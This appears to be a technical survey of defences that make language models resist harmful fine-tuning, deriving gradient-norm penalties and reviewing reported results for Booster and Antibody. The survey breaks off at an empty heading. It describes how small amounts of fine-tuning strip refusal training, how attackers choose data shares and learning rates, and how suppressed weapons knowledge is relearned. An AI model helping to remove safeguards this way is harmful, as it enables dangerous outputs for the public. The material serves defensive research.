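# Gradient-norm penalties as a substitute for simulated attacks in training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

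## What is the defender trying to prevent, and what would the ideal training objective be?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released or hosted language model on data that restores or teaches behaviour its developer tried to prevent. Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests before anyone else uses them, but a small amount of further training can undo this. In the best-known demonstration, Qi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to compromise a model's safety training with ten adversarially designed examples, for less than $0.20 (recounted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

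In one family of defences, the developer changes the model's weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. The developer can find such weights by simulating the attack during training and optimising the weights to make it less successful, but this takes a lot of compute. Penalising the size of the gradient of the loss on harmful data takes less compute, and developers hope it gives most of the same protection.

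### Loss, gradient, step

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which together form a vector θ. Whoever trains the model chooses example texts and scores the model's predictions on them with a loss. This is nearly always the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

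The gradient of the loss holds one slope per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Moving the weights against the gradient lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where the learning rate η sets how far each step goes. In practice the trainer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and passes it to an optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a very common choice, rescales the step for each weight according to the recent history of that weight's gradients. One pass through the dataset is an epoch.

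Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model, usually on far less data. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 LoRA adapter for it has about 262,000, under 2% as many. LoRA therefore takes fewer computing resources, and many experiments on harmful fine-tuning use it, but an attacker can choose to update all the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that most existing defences suit LoRA-sized updates and protect poorly against full-parameter attacks.

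The defender wants to keep the alignment loss f low and the harmful loss h high. The alignment loss is measured on safe answers, such as a refusal after a request for bomb-making instructions, and the harmful loss is measured on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The attacker fine-tunes the model to lower h. The gradient g = ∇h(θ), taken at the model's weights θ, determines the direction of the attacker's first step. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of h, describes how that gradient changes as the weights change.

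The letters f and h come from *Booster* by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), who also checked that h is worth guarding. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data and, separately, on SST2, a harmless set of film-review sentences. The harmful data lowered h sharply, even on harmful examples the model had never seen, and the model gave more harmful answers as training went on. SST2 raised h slightly. But h is an imperfect measure. The defended model began the attack with a lower harmful loss than the undefended one and still ended up giving fewer harmful answers because its loss then fell slowly, so how fast h falls may matter more than where it starts.

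### Who controls the training run

When a model's weights θ are open, anyone can download them, and the developer can't control what happens next. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) describes an attacker who chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The defender's position is worse because they commit once, while the attacker can inspect the result before picking a budget.

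The analysis has to limit the attacker's budget, because no defence would be meaningful against an unlimited one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, take 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps as a reasonable range. They exclude attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. That exclusion is sensible, but it still leaves a very wide range of budgets, and an attacker can continue past 5,000 steps.

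In a hosted fine-tuning service, by contrast, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training on its own machines. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer submits n examples, of which a share p is harmful, and that the provider cannot tell which ones are harmful. By default, they use 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and train with LoRA at rank 32, AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of ten and 20 epochs. This gives 2,000 steps, with an average of one harmful example in each batch. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Antibody* that harmful examples can get into a dataset by accident, so the customer may not intend harm.

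This diluted attack is enough to break ordinary safety training. When Huang and colleagues ran it on an undefended Llama-2-7B with SST2 as the benign task, the model answered 1.3% of harmful test requests harmfully after fine-tuning on clean data, 33.7% when 10% of the data was harmful, and 61.7% when 20% was.

Still, the provider has far more control here than the publisher of open weights. It chooses the optimiser and the learning rate, and it can cap the number of steps, mix refusals into the customer's data, or give less weight to examples that look harmful, as the second stage of *Antibody* does. It can also test the finished model before serving it. Preparing the weights in advance is therefore one defence among several, attractive mainly because the provider does it once instead of for every customer's request. For open weights, it is the only defence that remains after release. A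 good result in the hosted setting is therefore weak evidence that the same defence will work on open weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests the two settings separately, and for open weights it switches to harmful-only data and varies the attacker's learning rate by a factor of 200.

### What counts as a successful defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out four conditions for a defence, which later work has largely adopted. The first is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Strong resistance means that the model's harmfulness never exceeds a threshold the defender sets, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance requires only that crossing the threshold take many training steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Stability means that the defended model performs about as well on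 harmless tasks as it did before. Generalisation means that the defence works against harmful examples the defender did not have. Trainability, which is optional, means that honest users can still fine-tune the model at about the usual speed.

Much of the field aims at the weak form. *Representation Noising* (2024) defines resistance as maximising the minimum number of training steps a successful attack needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) frames the whole problem as slowing the attacker down.

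Researchers usually measure resistance by attacking the model and then giving it harmful test prompts. The attack success rate is the share of those prompts that the attacked model answers harmfully. The harmful score is essentially the same quantity, with a moderation model as the judge. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. Judging methods differ even when papers use the same terms. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* has a large language model grade each answer and counts only full marks as harmful. Zloczower and colleagues average a graded score between 0 and 1, so a result of 0.5 does not mean that half the answers were harmful. Figures from different papers are rarely comparable, even for the same base model.

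When the developer has tried to remove knowledge as well as willingness, the test is accuracy after relearning. Relearning is the recovery, through fine-tuning, of knowledge that such unlearning had suppressed. The usual exam is WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for expert knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model of Tamirisa and colleagues scored 70.5% on the biology part. (Some authors report one minus the accuracy, so that higher is better for the defender; about 0.75 then corresponds to guessing.)

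The number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs can be more informative than the final score. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model to recover its biology accuracy after an unlearning method called ELM had lowered it to 20%. Accuracy reached 61% after 120 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and 62% after about 23 steps at 10⁻⁵. The attacker chooses the learning rate, and this choice changed the model's apparent resistance about fivefold.

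Defenders need to measure retained utility separately. General benchmarks such as MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, measure stability, and accuracy on a harmless task after fine-tuning on it measures trainability. Utility after the attack also matters because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, an attacker who ends up with a harmful but incoherent model has not got what they wanted.

### The objective a defender would like to minimise

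Write A_T(θ) for the weights that result when an attacker starts from θ and takes T steps. The ideal defence then solves

minimise over θ: f(θ) − λ·h(A_T(θ)), subject to U(θ) ≥ u.

The first term keeps the released model's answers safe. The second, weighted by λ, rewards a high harmful loss after the attack. The constraint keeps some measure of usefulness U above a floor u. Without it, the problem has a trivial solution, which is to overwrite the weights with noise. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that this gives excellent tamper-resistance. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) provides a natural target for the second term, which is that a perfectly defended model would be no easier to adapt to the harmful task than a model with random weights. A defender can hardly do better, because the attacker could always start from random weights instead.

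The defender wants a low attack success rate. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* makes this its objective, minimizing the success rate after an attack with data unknown to the defender while keeping utility above a floor. The success rate is computed from a judge's verdicts on generated text, so it has no usable gradient, and training needs a differentiable loss as a substitute. That paper keeps the safe-answer loss f low at the attacked weights, while other papers keep the harmful loss h high there. These aims overlap but are not the same, because a model can become worse at harmful answers without becoming better at refusing.

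The defender must also choose which attacks A_T represents. Henderson and colleagues let the attacker search a set of adaptation procedures and keep the best one, which would replace h(A_T(θ)) with its minimum over that set. Tamirisa and colleagues average over a sample of attacks. The worst case describes open weights better, because an attacker can try ten learning rates and needs only one to work, but the average is easier to train on.

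This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The defender chooses θ in the outer problem, and the attacker minimises h in the inner one, whose result feeds into the outer objective. Hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning have the same structure, but in harmful fine-tuning the defender controls only the attacker's starting point. If h had a single minimum and the attacker trained until reaching it, no choice of θ would help, because every starting point would lead to the same place. Any protection therefore has to come from the finite length of the attack, or from a loss surface on which different starting points lead to different final parameters.

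The defender cannot solve this problem exactly, because they do not know the attacker's data, optimiser or learning rate and can only optimise against guesses. Simulating long attacks also takes a lot of compute. If the defender makes 1,000 updates to θ and simulates a fresh 1,000-step attack for each, the simulations alone require a million gradient computations.

Then there is the dependence of the attack on θ. Changing the start changes every later point on the path, and the defender's gradient has to account for that. For plain gradient descent, each step multiplies a small change in the weights by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, so the chain rule gives

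∇[h(A_T(θ))] = (I − ηH(θ₀))(I − ηH(θ₁)) ··· (I − ηH(θ_T₋₁)) ∇h(θ_T), with θ₀ = θ.

Software can multiply a vector by H without storing the matrix, but it needs the weights at each point of the path. For full-parameter tuning of a seven-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, one snapshot takes 14 gigabytes and a thousand take 14 terabytes. The defender can recompute the snapshots instead of storing them, but that takes more time.

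General-purpose solvers are of limited help. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) sorts them into three families. Methods that differentiate through the whole inner path run into this memory problem, and gradient-free search works poorly in many dimensions. The third family, implicit differentiation, skips the path and uses only the inner solution. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) notes that the exact inner solution is rarely available, so practitioners use the result of a finite number of steps instead. Implicit differentiation has a more basic problem with harmful fine-tuning. It measures how the inner minimum moves when the outer variable changes, but an isolated minimum of h does not move when only the attacker's starting point changes, so the method would return a gradient of zero.

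Defenders therefore mostly use one of two simplifications. The first, the practical form of bi-level training, shortens the simulated attack to K steps, with K usually well below T, and often also ignores the chain of matrices above. Its compute grows with K. The second uses only the gradient g at the released weights and adds to f a penalty that grows with ‖g‖, since a short gradient should give the attacker a poor first step. An intermediate method, the one-step look-ahead, measures the harmful loss or gradient again after a single small step along the harmful gradient. All three methods assume that resistance extends to the attacker's remaining steps. With K = 50 and T = 5,000, the simulation covers 1% of the attack, and the gradient penalty covers only its first direction.

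## How does a penalty on the gradient norm stand in for a simulated attack?

Suppose the attacker takes a single step of plain gradient descent. The attacked weights are then θ − ηg, and the ideal objective, f(θ) − λ·h(A_T(θ)), becomes

f(θ) − λ·h(θ − ηg).

For a small step, a penalty on the length of g captures most of what the attacker gains.

### From one step to a norm

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature at that point. For the harmful loss after one attack step it gives

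h(θ − ηg) = h(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η²·gᵀHg − …

The second term is the gradient multiplied by the displacement −ηg, and a vector multiplied by itself gives its squared length. The third term shrinks with η², so for a small enough step the attacker's gain is

h(θ) − h(θ − ηg) ≈ η‖g‖².

A gradient half as long therefore means a quarter of the progress on the first step. Substituting this into the one-step objective gives

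f(θ) − λh(θ) + λη‖g‖².

The defender wants the harmful loss h to be high at the released weights and to have a small gradient there. The gradient-norm penalty covers only the small gradient. Booster, for instance, penalises the drop in h over one step but doesn't separately reward a high h. Leaving out that reward gives the defender less reason to ruin the model's predictions, but it also means that nothing in the penalty keeps h high.

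Booster also divides the gradient by its length before stepping, so that the simulated step always has length α. Writing u = g/‖g‖ for the unit vector along the gradient, the expansion becomes

h(θ) − h(θ − αu) = α‖g‖ − ½α²·uᵀHu + …

and the drop is about α‖g‖, the plain norm instead of its square. The two penalties behave differently late in training. The slope of the squared norm fades as the gradient gets shorter, while the slope of the plain norm does not, so the plain norm keeps shortening a gradient that is already short.

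Both approximations need the curvature term to be small. For the normalised step, the ratio of the curvature term to the main term is ½α·uᵀHu/‖g‖, which grows as ‖g‖ shrinks. A step length that was safe at the start of the defender's training can therefore be too long by the end, because the penalty has reduced ‖g‖. A defender also cannot assume that curvature is negligible in language models. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that when a fine-tuned 70-million-parameter model was trained again on its pre-training data, the curvature term in the per-step change of the fine-tuning loss mattered more if the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated.

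### What the defender has to compute

To train against ‖g‖, the defender needs the gradient of ‖g‖. The squared length is Σᵢ gᵢ². Its derivative with respect to weight θⱼ is 2Σᵢ gᵢ·∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ, and because ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ is an entry of the Hessian, this is entry j of 2Hg. Taking the square root divides the result by 2‖g‖, which leaves

∇‖g‖ = Hg/‖g‖ = Hu.

For a model with seven billion weights, H has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. But the defender only needs the product Hu, which has one entry per weight. This Hessian-vector product also has a simple meaning: it is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along u. The defender can therefore estimate it by moving the weights a little, computing the gradient again and subtracting. Since ∇h(θ − αu) = g − αHu + O(α²), where O(α²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as α²,

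g − ∇h(θ − αu) = αHu + O(α²).

The left side contains only ordinary gradients. The right side is, to leading order, α times the gradient of the norm. One extra gradient evaluation has replaced the second derivative, and the defender's update direction is

∇f(θ) + λ[g − ∇h(θ − αu)].

This takes three gradient computations, one on safe answers and two on harmful ones. Huang and colleagues use this rule. The bracket is roughly αHu, so the effective weight on the norm is λα, which is 0.5 with their default values of λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

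Software can compute the Hessian-vector product Hu exactly without storing H, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) notes for a closely related objective. Papers in this area often present the finite difference as a way to avoid an infeasible Hessian, but its main advantage is that it runs on the gradient code the defender already has.

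The update does leave something out. The direction u depends on θ, so when the starting weights change, the simulated step turns. The exact gradient of the drop h(θ) − h(θ − αu) has an additional term for this:

(α/‖g‖)·H(I − uuᵀ)·∇h(θ − αu).

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies along u, so it maps g to zero. Since ∇h(θ − αu) differs from g only by about αHu, applying the matrix to it leaves a vector of order α. The omitted term multiplies this vector by another α, which makes the term of order α². The part the defender keeps is of order α, so the omission has little effect for small steps. Geometrically, the step has a fixed length, so a change in θ can only turn it, and because u is already the steepest direction, turning the step slightly barely changes how far the loss falls.

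Foret and colleagues drop the corresponding term from their own method. When they kept it in an initial experiment, the results got worse, which they call surprising and do not explain.

The argument depends on normalising the step. With a raw step of ηg, the difference between the two gradients is about ηHg, while the gradient of η‖g‖² is 2ηHg. Ignoring the step's dependence on θ therefore gives a gradient about half the correct size, however small η is. Its direction is still right to leading order, and doubling λ corrects the size, so a defender who tunes λ would probably never notice the error.

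### How long the simulated step should be

The error in the finite difference, once divided by α, is of order α, so shorter steps reduce it. But Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) warn in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* that if the steps are very short, the two gradients become too similar for their difference to be accurate.

Rounding makes this a practical concern with large models. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, a step of length 0.1 moves each weight by about 0.000001. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.0001, so rounding would erase most of the step. The defender needs to hold the shifted weights in a more precise format, or train far fewer weights, as LoRA does. Both harmful gradients should also come from the same batch, as they do in Booster. Different batches give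 different gradients even at identical weights, and the quantity the defender wants to measure shrinks with α, but this sampling noise does not.

Most of the extra computation comes from taking a second gradient on the same loss. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) puts the total at twice the computation of ordinary training and proposes penalising only a few chosen layers. This is reasonable for improving accuracy but riskier as a defence, since an attacker can update the layers that the defender left out.

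### A quadratic with two weights

If the harmful loss is h(x, y) = ½x² + 2y², its value at the weights θ = (3, 1) is 6.5. The gradient there is (x, 4y) = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). The Hessian H is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so the exact gradient of the norm is Hu = (0.6, 3.2).

A raw step with η = 0.01 should lower h by η‖g‖² = 0.25 and actually lowers it by 0.246. A normalised step with α = 0.1 should lower h by 0.5 and actually lowers it by 0.485. With α = 1, the predicted drop is 5 but the true drop is only 3.54, because the curvature term is no longer small.

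For the finite difference with α = 0.1, the step leads to (2.94, 0.92), where the gradient is (2.94, 3.68). Subtracting this gradient from (3, 4) leaves (0.06, 0.32), and dividing by 0.1 gives (0.6, 3.2). With α = 1, the step leads to (2.4, 0.2), where the gradient is (2.4, 0.8), and the difference is again (0.6, 3.2). Both estimates are exact because the gradient of a quadratic is linear.

Real losses are not quadratic, and adding (y − 1)³ to h shows how this affects the estimate. The added term leaves the loss, gradient and Hessian at (3, 1) unchanged and alters h only away from that point. The exact gradient of the norm at (3, 1) is therefore still (0.6, 3.2), but the estimate becomes (0.6, 3.01) at α = 0.1 and (0.6, 1.28) at α = 1. Making the step ten times as long increases the error in the second entry tenfold, from 6% to 60%.

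| Quantity, divided by α where needed | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the norm, Hu | (0.6, 3.2) | (0.6, 3.2) |
| Finite-difference estimate, quadratic loss | (0.6, 3.2) | (0.6, 3.2) |
| Finite-difference estimate, cubic piece added | (0.6, 3.01) | (0.6, 1.28) |
| Exact gradient of the one-step drop, quadratic loss | (0.623, 3.131) | (0.830, 2.509) |

The last row includes the term that Booster's update omits. On the quadratic, this term is the entire difference between the last row and the estimate. Its length is about 2% of the estimate's at α = 0.1 and about 22% at α = 1.

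Booster's tuning results suggest that long steps do damage in language models too. With λ = 50 and α = 0.1, 23.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful. With λ = 5 and α = 1, over 70% were. The product λα is the same in both runs, so they should have given similar results if the approximation held. A heavier penalty can't explain the gap, which leaves the step length α as the cause.

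### Minimum or plateau

The gradient is also zero at a minimum of h, where the model is as harmful as fine-tuning could make it, so a defender who only reduces the gradient norm may be training the model to comply with harmful requests.

The quadratic shows this. A step of size 0.1 against Hu moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2.94, 0.68). This shortens the gradient from 5 to 4.0, as intended, but it also lowers the harmful loss h from 6.5 to 5.2. Repeating the step leads to (0, 0), the only point where the gradient vanishes and also the point where h is lowest, so the defender ends up doing the attacker's fine-tuning.

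Whether the penalty raises or lowers the harmful loss h depends on the curvature along the attacker's direction. A small step of size s against Hu changes h by about −s‖g‖·uᵀHu, so the penalty lowers h if uᵀHu is positive and raises it if uᵀHu is negative. For example, suppose the loss follows an S-shaped slope from a low valley to a high plateau. The lower half gets steeper on the way up, so the penalty pushes a model there down towards the valley. The upper half gets gentler on the way up, so the penalty pushes a model there towards the plateau. The effect therefore depends on where training starts and what else constrains the model.

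With cross-entropy loss, it is easier to get a small gradient by lowering the loss on harmful answers than by keeping it high. Before computing probabilities, a language model produces one raw score per possible token, called a logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to these logits has a length between 1 − p and about 1.41 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. The length is at most 0.14 when p is 0.9, and at least 0.99 when p is 0.01. A harmful answer with a high loss therefore always has a long gradient with respect to the logits.

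A region where the loss is high but flat has to come from parts of the network before the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by a matrix that describes how strongly the logits respond to each weight. When the logit gradient is large, the weight gradient can be small only if that matrix shrinks it, meaning that small weight changes barely affect the relevant logits, or if the contributions of different tokens and examples cancel. Cancellation is poor protection because an attacker who fine-tunes on a different selection of harmful examples gets a sum that no longer cancels.

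The alignment loss f therefore has to keep the model out of the valley. Nguyen and colleagues, whose Antibody defence looks for a flat region of the harmful loss, acknowledge that minimising that loss alone would encourage harmful outputs. They rely on the alignment loss to keep the harmful loss high. This works because probabilities sum to one, so a model that almost always starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal can rarely start with compliance.

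This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Training software usually averages the loss over tokens, but a model can refuse by making only the first few tokens of a harmful answer unlikely. Suppose the model gives the first token of a 100-token harmful answer a probability of 0.01, and gives each later token a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. The model almost always refuses, yet the average harmful loss is only 0.73. So h can be fairly low even when f is low, and the penalty can then push h lower still without disturbing the refusals.

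Booster's results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The defended model starts the attack with a lower harmful loss, as expected if the penalty had moved it partway toward a minimum of that loss. When Huang and colleagues raised λ from 20 to 100, the share of harmful answers after the attack rose from 5.2% to 77.2%. They suggest that too strong a penalty keeps the model from optimising the safety loss properly. A defender can check whether the model is heading for a minimum of the harmful loss by logging h alongside ‖g‖ during training and seeing whether both fall together.

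A high h with a zero gradient at just one point is not enough. The top of a hill has zero gradient, but a small push in any direction starts a descent. In the bound Zhao and colleagues give, the change in loss between two nearby points is at most the distance between them times the gradient norm at some point on the line joining them. That point need not be θ, so the attacker's progress stays small only while the gradient norm stays small along the route. This is why defenders talk of a flat region and not just a flat point.

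### Where the idea came from

Gradient-norm penalties first became popular as a way to make models more accurate on new data. The motivation was an old observation that models tend to generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small weight changes barely alter the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the method of Foret and colleagues, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss L. It takes a step of length ρ uphill, to where L is approximately highest nearby, and then updates the original weights with the gradient found there. To first order, it minimises

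L(θ + ρu) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖,

where u now points along the gradient of L. The defender's one-step version with a normalised step minimises

−h(θ − αu) ≈ −h(θ) + α‖g‖,

in addition to f. The norm has the same sign in both, but the loss has the opposite sign. Foret and colleagues want a low, flat region of a loss they are trying to reduce, so they probe uphill for the worst nearby case. The defender wants a high, flat region of a loss the attacker will reduce, so the probe goes downhill, where the attacker will go. Applying sharpness-aware minimisation directly to h would produce a model that is harmful and hard to nudge out of it.

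Zhao and colleagues made the penalty explicit. They minimised L + μ‖∇L‖ and estimated the gradient of the norm with the same kind of finite difference, using an uphill step of length r. Their update is a mixture of two gradients,

(1 − μ/r)·∇L(θ) + (μ/r)·∇L(θ + ru),

and setting μ = r removes the first of them and gives back sharpness-aware minimisation. Choosing μ and r separately worked a little better. For one image classifier on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the test error was 18.99% with ordinary training, 16.53% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 16.02% with the tuned penalty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this regulariser can be reduced to a form similar to their own.

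The same estimate has also been used to repair models. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned speech models containing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an answer the attacker chose. They found that the neurons responsible for the backdoor had unusually large gradients on clean recordings, so they penalised the gradient norm on clean data to suppress those neurons. On one network, the average success rate of five backdoor attacks fell from 91.7% to 9.7%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 94.5% to 90.4%. This repair aims for both a low loss and a small gradient, so it is not a problem if the penalty moves the model toward a minimum of the loss.

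Thomas Kwa's forum post *An idea for removing knowledge from models* proposed gradient descent on the norm of the gradient that fine-tuning would use, to destroy a capability so completely that fine-tuning could not recover it. A variant in the post minimises the product of that gradient with a frozen copy of itself. The variant's gradient is Hg and the norm's is Hg/‖g‖, so both move the weights in the same direction and differ only in step length.

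Kwa suspected that the idea was already in the literature. The only reply cited the fast gradient sign method, but that method changes a model's inputs, not its weights. As written, the proposal has no term that keeps the loss on the unwanted capability high. A model that is good at a task tends to have a small gradient on it, so minimizing the gradient norm could leave the capability intact or even improve it.

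## Which defences use this idea, and what did their tests find?

Booster is the plainest application of the penalty to language models. In full, it minimises

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − αu)],

where u is again the unit vector along the harmful gradient. Later defences adapt the penalty's weight during training, add a second kind of perturbation, or try to shrink the harmful gradient by changing particular units inside the network.

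### Booster against a diluted attack

Booster computes three gradients per step, so it takes roughly three times as long as ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues used it to train LoRA adapters for 20 epochs on 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails. The attacker's harmful examples came from the same distribution, which made the test easier than one with an unfamiliar kind of harm.

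An earlier attempt directly rewarded a high harmful loss after the simulated step, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Penalising only the drop in harmful loss avoided this.

The tests compared Booster with two other defences that also act before fine-tuning. Vaccine trains on safe answers while adding worst-case perturbations to the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising*, pushes the embeddings of harmful text towards random noise. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after LoRA fine-tuning on SST2 mixed with harmful data. The attacker trained for 20 epochs in batches of ten. A harmful pass is one use of one harmful example, so 100 harmful examples over 20 epochs make 2,000 passes.

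| Attacker's data | Steps | Harmful passes | Undefended | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples, 10% harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 2,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 examples, 15% harmful | 2,000 | 3,000 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
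| 1,500 examples, 10% harmful | 3,000 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 2,000 | 4,000 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 2,000 examples, 10% harmful | 4,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 5,000 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Huang and colleagues varied the harmful share and the size of the dataset in separate experiments, but their results are fairly consistent when compared by the number of harmful passes. The undefended model gave harmful answers 33.7% of the time after 2,000 passes, and Booster's model reached 33.6% after 4,000. The delay was proportionally longer at lower levels of harm, where the undefended model reached about 20% after 1,000 passes and Booster's model after 3,000. Booster therefore roughly doubles or triples the exposure an attacker needs. This is a real gain, but the resistance is still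 weak, because half of the model's answers were harmful by 5,000 passes.

Booster also lowered the harmful score on two other models under the default attack of 2,000 steps with 10% harmful data. The score fell from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. Booster had little effect when Huang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Its model gave 36.7% harmful answers, compared with 40.7% for the undefended model. That attack used 700 examples and ran for about 7,000 steps, and its length may partly explain the failure.

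Booster had little effect on accuracy at legitimate tasks. After the default attack, accuracy on SST2 was 93.2% with Booster and 93.1% without it. Before any attack, Gemma-2-9B solved 13.4% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with Booster and 13.8% with ordinary safety training.

The harmful loss during the defender's own training is more surprising. Ordinary safety training raised it from 1.58 to 3.92 as a side effect of teaching refusals, but with Booster it ended at 1.74. The two models fitted the safe answers about equally well. Booster's penalty therefore cancelled most of the rise that safety training would have produced, and left the model at a point where the harmful loss falls slowly.

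This may also explain what happens when the defender has too little harmful data. Fifty harmful examples were enough for a score of 5.1%, but the score was 54.0% with 20 examples and 65.9% with five, the latter about twice that of the undefended model. Presumably the penalty still kept the harmful loss low, but made it flat only for the few answers used in training.

Shortening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the harmful score from 8.3% to 4.7%, even though it also cut the effective weight λα to a tenth. But differences of a few points may be noise, because the run with all 5,000 harmful examples scored 4.0% in the data-size experiment and 8.3% in the main comparison.

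These results also call for caution because the commonly used BeaverTails splits overlap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the defender's data, the attacker's data and the test prompts share examples. They built three separate splits and tested Booster again on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 SST2 examples, 20% of them harmful. At a batch size of 16, this LoRA attack takes about 1,250 steps. Booster lowered the harmful score from 36.3% to 14.3%, so most of its benefit remains when the splits don't overlap.

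Booster depends on having enough safe and harmful examples. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the safe and harmful sets together from 4,972 pairs to 1,000, its average score over three tasks worsened from 13.1% to 39.3%. Huang and colleagues could manage with 50 harmful examples because they still had thousands of safe ones.

### Antibody's adaptive weight

Antibody starts from flatness instead of from a simulated attacker. Nguyen and colleagues define the sharpness of the harmful loss as the furthest it can fall within a distance ρ of the current weights:

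s(θ) = h(θ) − min h(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

Among the weights with the lowest sharpness s(θ), the method looks for those with the lowest alignment loss f. Finding the true minimum of h inside the ball would require a separate optimisation, so the method approximates it with one normalised gradient step of length ρ. The sharpness then becomes h(θ) − h(θ − ρu), which is Booster's penalty with ρ in place of α.

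The difference lies in how much weight the penalty gets. At each step, Antibody looks for the update direction closest to the alignment gradient ∇f that still reduces the sharpness by a required amount a. The solution is

∇f + λₜ∇s, with λₜ = max{0, (a − ∇s·∇f)/‖∇s‖²}.

If following ∇f alone already flattens the harmful loss enough, λₜ is zero and the step is ordinary safety training. Otherwise λₜ is just large enough to meet the requirement. Nguyen and colleagues set a to ξ‖∇s‖² with ξ = 5, which gives

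λₜ = max{0, 5 − ∇s·∇f/‖∇s‖²}.

λₜ is 5, Booster's default, when the gradients for safety training and flattening are perpendicular. It falls when the angle between them is smaller and rises when the angle is larger. If λₜ is held constant, the update is the same as Booster's.

The benefit of this adjustment is less clear than the derivation suggests. On AGNEWS, a set of news articles to sort by topic, the adaptive weight cut Booster's harmful score from 15.9% to 9.0%, and Nguyen and colleagues write that it lowers the score consistently. But on GSM8K, adaptive flattening alone scored 13.0% in their ablation, higher than the 9.1% for Booster with its constant weight in the same setting. Both figures come from Llama-2-7B after about 1,250 LoRA steps on data with 20% harmful examples.

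Antibody's flattening changed the gradients in the intended direction. Nguyen and colleagues computed the gradient norm for individual examples just before the customer's fine-tuning began. Harmful examples had clearly smaller gradients after flattening than after ordinary safety training. In the flattened model, their gradients were also smaller than those of harmless examples, whereas after ordinary safety training they were relatively large. Nguyen and colleagues plot these distributions without summary statistics, so the size of the reduction is hard to compare with the drop in harmful answers.

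### Why small gradients need a second stage

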